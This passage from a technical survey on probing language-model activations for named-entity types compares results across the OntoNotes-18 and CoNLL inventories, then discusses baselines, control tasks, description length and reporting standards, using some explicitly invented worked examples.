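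The first row comes from Morand and colleagues' mention detector. The last row comes from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, in which Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) gave a model only the activation at a name's last token and trained a prompt to make the model write out the whole name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but one of them reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences.

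These results do not show a steady progression from coarse to fine. The coarsest distinction is available first, but individual entities peak earlier than Few-NERD's types, which are much broader. One possible explanation is that specific information is strongest in early layers and broad categories are strongest in later ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) provides some support for this, reporting that the layers that best separated broad categories matched human judgements of typicality (how good an example of its category something is) less well than the input embeddings did. If Shachar and colleagues' test mainly measures coarse distinctions, its peak in the middle layers of Llama would also fit this explanation.

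The evidence against this account is about as strong. Names are as specific as entities, yet they were easiest to reconstruct from middle layers. The peak comes much earlier in Mistral than in Llama. In BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found that groups based on dictionary meaning were most common in the lowest layers, while capitalisation, which marks names, became more prominent higher up. The studies also use different models, texts and measures. Sakata and colleagues, for example, fed each sentence to the model twice and took the activation from the second copy, so that it could reflect words that come after the name. *Latent Taxonomies* can't settle the matter because it took its choice of layers from earlier work.

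A direct comparison would take little work. It would sort pairs of Few-NERD mentions into four kinds: the same entity, different entities of the same fine type, different fine types under one coarse type, and different coarse types. Computing Shachar and colleagues' score between each kind and the next at every layer would give separate curves for identity, fine types and coarse types on the same activations. Until someone does this, it is safest to choose the layer separately for each level of an inventory.

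### Marking the types a model merges or splits

The check should come before the main experiment and use different documents. It groups annotated mentions by their activations, without using their type labels, through clustering or latent subclass learning. For decoder models, the activations usually come from the last token of the name. The model must not have been fine-tuned on entity labels. *DeformAr* (2025), by contrast, clusters the final layer of fine-tuned entity taggers into 3, 4 and 9 groups to compare them with different levels of annotation. That is a sensible way to examine a tagger, but any agreement between the groups and the annotation may come from the tagger's training.

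The number of groups limits how fine the distinctions can be. A clustering tree avoids the need to choose one number, because one can cut it into 20 groups, then 50, then 200, and record where two types first separate. Types that separate only at 200 groups are still distinguished, but weakly.

Each type then needs its own precision and recall. If n_tg mentions of type t are in group g, n_t is the size of the type and n_g the size of the group, the B-cubed values are

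precision = Σ_g (n_tg / n_t) · (n_tg / n_g)

recall = Σ_g (n_tg / n_t)²

Some invented counts show why it is better not to combine them:

| Case | Precision | Recall | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 persons in three groups of 500, 300 and 200, with nothing else in them | 1.00 | 0.38 | split |
| 600 GPEs in one group with 400 NORPs | 0.60 | 1.00 | merged |
| 1,000 cardinals, half in their own group and half with 500 ordinals | 0.75 | 0.50 | line drawn elsewhere |

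The split type has an F1 of 0.55 and the merged one 0.75, although only the split is consistent with the inventory. For merged types, Michael and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly two labels tend to occur in the same group. It is 1 when the labels occur only together, 0 when they are independent and −1 when they never share a group.

Shuffling the type labels among the mentions gives a chance level to compare these values with. Running the check on a lexical baseline shows which groups come from the words alone, and repeating it with several random starts or samples of documents shows which groups are stable.

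Sparse autoencoder latents could replace clusters, but a parent type can look incomplete because of absorption, where the parent latent is inactive on some inputs that activate a child latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often the parent is active when the child is. They also describe a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger, and test for it by correlating the two activations. In their experiments on images, both forms damaged the hierarchies.

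Applied to OntoNotes-18, the published findings on ELMo and BERT-like models would give marks like these:

| Types | What the groups contained | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| PERSON | one clear category in ELMo; mixed with places and nationalities by one method in BERT, divided by sport by another | depends on model and method |
| PERCENT, MONEY | neighbouring but separate groups of decimals | supported |
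| GPE, NORP | "Sweden" together with "Swedish" | merged |
| ORDINAL, CARDINAL | small numbers together with ordinals | line drawn elsewhere |
| EVENT, LAW, LANGUAGE | no group of their own | undecided, too rare |

A newer model needs its own table. The marks should accompany the original labels, not replace them, because it would be circular to redraw the inventory to fit the clusters and then probe for it. If a supervised probe distinguishes two merged types well, the model does encode the difference, but probably as a small part of the activation. Researchers should test the probe's direction causally before relying on it. Reporting the mix of subtypes, as recommended earlier, is especially important for a split type. An undecided type needs more examples, which for OntoNotes' laws and languages means annotating more text.

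## Comparing probe results obtained with different inventories

On OntoNotes-18, Tenney and colleagues report an F1 of 96.5% for BERT-large, and Popovič and Färber report 79.3% for GPT-2 XL, a larger and slightly newer model. On CoNLL-2003, which has four types, GPT-2 XL scores 85.1%. Most of the gap between BERT and GPT-2, and most of the gap between four types and eighteen, comes from something other than how well the models encode entity types.

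### Two scores on the same eighteen types

Tenney and colleagues' probe receives the correct boundaries of every mention, so its only possible error is choosing the wrong type. Its input is a learned weighted average of the model's layers, reduced to 256 numbers per token.

Popovič and Färber's system, EMBER, takes unmarked text and combines the two classifiers described earlier. One predicts types, and the other finds boundaries from the attention weights of every head in the network. EMBER outputs a mention only where both classifiers detect one, and the mention counts as correct only if its boundaries and type both match the annotation.

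Popovič and Färber also tested the typing classifier alone, with the boundaries given. That result makes it possible to split the gap into steps:

| Model and task | F1 on OntoNotes-18 |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, boundaries given | 96.5% |
| ELMo, boundaries given | 95.6% |
| GPT (2018), boundaries given | 92.5% to 92.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, boundaries given | 92.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, boundaries to be found | 79.3% |

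About 13 of the 17 points come from having to find the mentions. The other four are the difference between BERT-large and the two GPT models, which read from left to right. Reading in this order can cause errors. In "Harry Potter is a book title", Popovič and Färber's probe labels the name as a person because the model has not yet reached the words "book title".

Reading direction can't explain the whole four-point difference, though. The lexical baseline, which uses no context, scores 91.8% with BERT-large's word embeddings and 88.6% with GPT's, so most of the difference is present before either model uses context. Context does help BERT more, closing 57% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with 34% to 38% for GPT.

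Tenney and colleagues trained on about 128,000 OntoNotes mentions, while the standard split has 81,828, so even two scores on OntoNotes-18 may not come from the same test mentions.

### Four types against eighteen

EMBER's results on the two datasets come from the same method and model, so comparing them is a better way to look for an effect of the inventory.

| GPT-2 XL | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes-18 | Difference (points) |
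|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, test data | 89.0% | 87.8% | 1.2 |
| Recall, test data | 81.6% | 72.2% | 9.4 |
| F1, test data | 85.1% | 79.3% | 5.9 |
| F1, validation data | 90.5% | 79.4% | 11.1 |
| F1, validation data, boundaries given | 95.5% | 92.7% | 2.7 |

Nearly all of the difference is in recall. The system misses more mentions on OntoNotes, but the mentions it outputs are almost as likely to be correct as those on CoNLL. When the boundaries are given, the score drops by only 2.7 points from four types to eighteen, and some of that drop may be due to the more varied text.

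Small differences in F1 call for caution because they can have causes unrelated to the number of types. F1 was 5.3 points lower on CoNLL's test data than on its validation data, a gap nearly as large as the one between the datasets on test data. CoNLL's test stories date from a later month than the rest and have more labelling errors, and Popovič and Färber chose their settings on the validation data.

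In two smaller experiments, the number of types predicts the score poorly. BC5CDR, a biomedical corpus, has two types, chemicals and diseases. GPT-2 XL types its mentions with 98.9% accuracy, but the full system reaches only 75.1%, which is lower than its score on OntoNotes, with eighteen types. WNUT2017 has six types and covers new and unusual names in text written by internet users. Typing alone reaches only 61.1% on it.

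#### Rankings of models

A ranking of models might seem safer than a raw score, since every model faces the same data. EMBER's seven models do rank identically on the two datasets:

| Model | Attention heads | CoNLL | OntoNotes | CoNLL, boundaries given | OntoNotes, boundaries given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 85.1% | 79.3% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 84.6% | 79.1% | 95.9% | 92.9% |
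| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 83.9% | 78.9% | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | 448 | 83.7% | 76.7% | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 82.3% | 76.6% | 95.6% | 93.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 81.7% | 76.5% | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 78.9% | 71.9% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

The ranking follows the number of attention heads. Each head supplies one input to the classifier that finds mentions, so a model with more heads gives that classifier more inputs, regardless of how well the model represents types. When the mention boundaries are given, GPT-2 XL drops from first place to fifth on CoNLL and sixth on OntoNotes, and the two rankings no longer agree. On OntoNotes, six of the seven models are then within 0.7 points of one another, too close to rank confidently.

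The agreement between rankings also weakens with newer models. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, beats GPT-2 XL on CoNLL (86.0%) but falls just below it on OntoNotes (79.1%). Stable rankings across inventories are therefore mildly reassuring about a method, but they can reflect something other than entity typing.

### One detector, three annotation schemes

The detector built by Morand and colleagues assigns no types, so the number of types cannot directly affect its score. Without training on the three datasets, it found 94.8% of the mentions in CoNLL, 73.0% in OntoNotes and 42.0% in ACE 2005. When overlapping mentions are not allowed, as with EMBER, the figures fall to 86.4%, 59.0% and 32.5%. The differences between datasets come from the text and from what the annotators chose to mark.

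Morand and colleagues explain the ACE result, as described earlier, but not the OntoNotes one. When comparing the schemes, however, they point to OntoNotes' many numerical and temporal values, such as "fifteen minutes" and "9.80 %". CoNLL's annotators marked none of these, so they probably explain the OntoNotes result.

Simple arithmetic shows what this explanation requires. Suppose the detector finds names in OntoNotes as often as in CoNLL, and let v be the share of OntoNotes mentions that are dates or numbers and r the detector's recall on them. Then

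73.0 = 94.8 · (1 − v) + r · v

If the detector missed every date and number, v would have to be 23% to account for the whole gap. If v were lower, dates and numbers could not account for all of it. If v were 30%, r would have to be 22%, and if v were 40%, r would have to be 40%. Counting the dates and numbers in the corpus would narrow the possibilities, and recall for each type, which Morand and colleagues do not report, would show whether dates and numbers explain the gap.

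Other causes probably contribute. Boundary errors like the 6,171 that Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected in the training data would explain up to 7.5 of the 22 points if the detector missed all mentions with such errors. Recall is also just as low, at 73.6%, on FabNER, a corpus of manufacturing abstracts whose twelve categories include no dates.

Morand and colleagues then built a complete tagger. They adapted the detector to each dataset and trained a small network to classify each mention by type, using its first and last tokens. The network had an extra class for spans that are not labeled as entities in the dataset.

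| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes-18 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER (all weights trained) | 88.7% | 89.0% | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, frozen | 87.3% | 85.4% | 1.9 |
| BERT-base, frozen | 85.0% | 82.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, frozen | 84.8% | 80.4% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, frozen | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, frozen | 86.8% | 81.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, frozen (EMBER) | 85.1% | 79.3% | 5.9 |

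The effect of using eighteen types depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed amount from a score can't account for it. The difference is largest for models that process text from left to right, smaller for those that use the whole sentence, and absent for GLiNER, whose weights are all trained for the task. A likely reason is that OntoNotes has more long mentions, such as titles and dates, whose extent is clear only from the words that follow.

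### Baselines and their limits

One way to put scores on a common scale is to measure how far a probe gets from some baseline b towards a perfect score:

(score − b) / (1 − b)

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common type. It would be right about 30% of the time on CoNLL, judging by its training mentions, and 15.9% on OntoNotes-18. If scores are rescaled so that this baseline gets 0% and perfect accuracy gets 100%, GPT-2 XL with entity boundaries given scores 93.5% on CoNLL and 91.4% on OntoNotes-18, and the difference between the inventories shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.1. Rescaling corrects for lucky guesses, but a type that is obvious from the words themselves still counts as much as one that requires context.

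The lexical baseline handles the obvious types, and BERT-large beats it by only 4.7 points on OntoNotes-18. Tenney and colleagues also found that a probe given an unordered list of the sentence's words recovers between 20% and 50% of what context adds for entity types, depending on the model. A gain over the lexical baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model encodes the mention's role in the sentence. The baseline also has to be computed separately for each inventory, because dates and percentages make OntoNotes-18 unusually easy for it.

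#### Untrained models

An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights, so whatever a probe achieves on it does not come from anything the model learned. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, give such figures for GPT-2 small on OntoNotes-18, with the boundaries given:

| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 87.8% | 29.8% |
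| Two-layer probe | 88.4% | 35.9% |
| Prompting | 93.8% | 15.9% |

In prompting, the model predicts the entity type as its next token, without a classifier. Its input is 200 trained vectors, followed by the sentence and then the mention again. On the untrained model, prompting does no better than always predicting the most common type, whereas both probes learn something from random activations, presumably by memorising words.

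In the table, two ways of reading the same types from the same model also differ by six points, which is more than EMBER's score dropped because of the inventory when the boundaries were given. Repeating the mention after the sentence probably helps because a left-to-right model can then use the words that followed the first mention.

#### Repeated names

Memorising works because names recur. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always an organisation in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test data without any help from context. Such items make up 86.9% of the CoNLL test data and 70.5% of OntoNotes'. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed them, linear probes on BERT-base and on an untrained copy of it changed as follows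 (the "all items" figures follow from the percentage drops they report):

| Accuracy | CoNLL, all items | CoNLL, repeats removed | OntoNotes, all items | OntoNotes, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 96.8% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| Untrained BERT-base | 82.8% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 35.8% |

BERT's advantage on CoNLL disappears, but this doesn't show that the two inventories are equally hard. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, the CoNLL items are single tokens, including ordinary words labelled O, while the OntoNotes items are whole mentions. That would also explain the untrained model's 82.8% on CoNLL, which is about what a probe scores by always predicting O. With a two-layer probe, a difference of two points remains after the removal (86.6% against 84.6%).

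The removal also makes the test harder by leaving only names that never occurred in training and names that occurred there with several labels. Names with several labels are difficult for any method. Splitting the data by entity, as recommended earlier for individual names, avoids selecting for ambiguous names.

#### Control tasks

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure memorisation directly. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random label, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

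Li and colleagues built a control task for parts of speech. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random labels right on trained GPT-2 but only 35.8% on the untrained model. With prompting, the figures were 74.5% and 7.7%. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the model as well as on the probe, probably because training makes words easier to tell apart.

Selectivity is also hard to compare across inventories because it depends on how often each type occurs. Suppose a probe memorizes the random types of 40% of names and otherwise guesses the most common type. It would get 58% of the control task right with CoNLL's type frequencies and 50% with OntoNotes'. If its accuracy on the real task were 95% on CoNLL and 93% on OntoNotes, its selectivity would be 37 points on CoNLL and 43 on OntoNotes. The longer inventory would look better, although the probe memorizes the same share of names in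 both cases. And if no name occurs in both training and test data, a control task cannot measure memorization, because the probe has never seen the test names' labels.

### Description length and skewed labels

Description length scores a probe in bits instead of by accuracy. It is the length of a message between two researchers who both have the activations. One also has the labels and sends them to the other, using the probe's probabilities to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a probe that is confident and right makes the message very short. The total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe, which penalises memorising. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced this measure to probing in 2020.

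The usual summary is compression, the length of the message under a uniform code divided by its length with the probe. A uniform code spends log₂ K bits on every label, where K is the number of types. This makes compression a poor way to compare inventories, because a skewed distribution of types raises it without any help from the model. A predictor that knows only how common each type is, and ignores the activations, needs H bits per label, where H is the entropy of the types. Its compression is log₂ K / H:

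| Labels | Uniform code (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Compression from frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL mentions | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| OntoNotes-18 mentions | 4.17 | 3.28 | 1.27 |
| CoNLL tokens, with O | 2.32 | 1.02 | 2.3 |
| OntoNotes-18 tokens, with O | 4.25 | about 0.90 | about 4.7 |

The last row assumes that entity tokens are distributed across types in the same proportions as mentions. A compression of 4.7 for a token probe on OntoNotes-18 would sound impressive but be meaningless.

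Dividing the entropy by the probe's message length, H / L, removes this advantage, because a probe that knows only the type frequencies then scores 1 on any inventory. For example, suppose one probe needs 0.30 bits per mention on CoNLL and another needs 0.50 on OntoNotes-18. Their compression is 6.7 and 8.3 relative to a uniform code, which favours the OntoNotes probe, but 6.5 and 6.6 relative to entropy, which is almost a tie. Entropy still does not distinguish easy types from hard ones. Using the lexical baseline's message length in place of H would partly correct for this.

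#### Is it worth the trouble?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is needed for large datasets. In the standard approximation, describing a probe with p weights, trained on n examples, costs about

(p / 2) · log₂ n

bits. This is the same for a trained and an untrained model of equal size, so comparing their description lengths would amount to comparing their ordinary losses.

That argument does not apply when the inventories differ, because a probe for more types needs more weights. The formula is also a poor approximation for entity types, because it is meant for datasets with far more examples than weights, and these datasets are too small. On Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe has 2,049 free parameters per contrast between types, with three contrasts for CoNLL and seventeen for OntoNotes-18. Describing the probe would take 1.9 bits per training mention on CoNLL and 3.5 on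 OntoNotes-18 according to the formula. Sending the labels using their frequencies alone takes about as many bits, so no probe could look worthwhile by this measure.

Description length has to be measured by actually encoding the labels. One can send the labels in blocks and retrain the probe after each block, so that it always predicts labels it has not yet seen. Labels in the early blocks take more bits to encode, so comparisons between inventories should use the same number of mentions.

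### Changing only the labels

Baselines can correct a comparison only so far. Changing only the labels, as in the relabelling experiments proposed earlier, is more reliable. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, did this for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", "gave" is the predicate and the other words fill roles such as giver and recipient. Linguists have devised several schemes for these roles, and three of them cover the same English sentences:

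| Scheme | Role labels in the English data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% |

Kuznetsov and Gurevych used linear probes on a multilingual version of BERT to compare role labels from PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet. Accuracy fell by only four points as the number of labels rose from 5 to 189, but they were mainly interested in which layers the probes used. Each probe learned a weight for every layer, separately for the predicate and for the word filling the role. For the word filling the role, the weights were much the same under all three schemes. For the predicate, the PropBank probe relied on the layers that also served for predicting syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers that identify the word itself. This is probably because VerbNet and FrameNet define roles for groups of verbs with related meanings,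 so the probe needs information about which verb is present.

The German results show that label sets with the same scheme name are not necessarily comparable. In German, probe results for PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet annotation and, unlike the English ones, are consistent within groups of related verbs.

The experiment shows that the choice of labels can change which layers a probe uses, but it does not isolate the effect of granularity, because the schemes differ in their principles of classification as well as in their number of labels. The learned weights show only which layers the probe used, and other layers may contain the same information.

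None of the entity-type studies described so far changes only the inventory. Runge and Hovy come fairly close with their 20, 33 and 60 types, but adding types also added entities. In five of EMBER's seven models, the best layer for typing was earlier for OntoNotes-18 than for CoNLL (in GPT-2 XL, for example, layer 30 rather than 36, out of 48), and in the other two it was later. This is weak evidence that the inventory affects the best layer, because the texts differ too. A proper test would be to relabel OntoNotes with the conversion table and repeat Kuznetsov and Gurevych's analysis.

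### What to report

A reader can compare a result with others only if the paper gives enough detail to rule out the causes above.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Inventory | every type by name, the annotation it comes from, any merging, and the treatment of O, dates and numbers |
| Text | release of the corpus, documents left out, the split, and the number of mentions in each part |
| Boundaries | whether the probe received them, and if not, separate scores for finding and typing mentions |
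| Activations | model, layer or mix of layers, token position, and number of inputs to each classifier |
| Label distribution | mentions per type and entropy in bits |
| Baselines | most common type, word embeddings and an untrained model, all on the same mentions |
| Repetition | share of test names that also occur in training, and the score on the others |
| Scores | precision and recall for each type, with intervals, and bits per mention |
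| Confusion matrix | counts for every pair of correct and predicted types, at the finest level |

The confusion matrix is especially useful because other researchers can add together its rows and columns to score the probe under a coarser inventory without access to the model.

### Re-scoring a fine probe with coarse types

Suppose a fine-grained probe is given the boundaries of 1,000 mentions of six OntoNotes types and predicts the type of each mention. The counts are invented. Each row shows a correct type, and each column shows a predicted type.

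| Correct type | PERSON | ORG. | GPE | FACILITY | NORP | EVENT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON | 285 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 300 |
| ORGANIZATION | 8 | 220 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 250 |
| GPE | 2 | 8 | 225 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 250 |
| FACILITY | 1 | 9 | 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| NORP | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 120 |
| EVENT | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 30 |

The diagonal adds up to 871, so the fine-grained accuracy is 87.1%. A separate probe, trained on CoNLL's four types, gets 90.0% on the same mentions. The two figures are not comparable, because the fine-grained probe had more wrong labels to choose from.

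The conversion table maps GPE and FACILITY to LOC, and NORP and EVENT to MISC. Confusing two types with the same parent then no longer counts as an error. There are 15 such confusions within LOC and 2 within MISC, which brings the number of correct answers to 888, or 88.8%. The accuracy gap with the coarse probe shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.2.

Macro F1 changes much more, from 80.6% to 87.7%, because the two weakest types, FACILITY and EVENT, become part of larger classes. This seven-point difference comes from the change of inventory, since the probe's predictions are the same in both cases.

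As with Dalvi and colleagues' merged tags, the gain needs to be compared with the gain from a random merger. Randomly grouping the six types into two pairs and two single types would merge 2 of the 15 possible pairs and remove, on average, 129 · 2/15 ≈ 17 of the 129 errors. The conversion table also removes 17, so in this example the fine probe's errors do not tend to fall within CoNLL's types. The most common confusion, with 32 cases, is between GPE and NORP, which CoNLL assigns to different types.

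The 1.2-point difference could be due to chance. Both probes typed the same mentions, so the difference depends only on the mentions that exactly one of them got right. If the coarse probe alone was right on 40 of the 1,000 mentions and the fine probe alone on 28, the standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 28) / 1,000, or 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.8 points. With these counts, the fine probe may be just as good at the coarse types as the probe trained on them.
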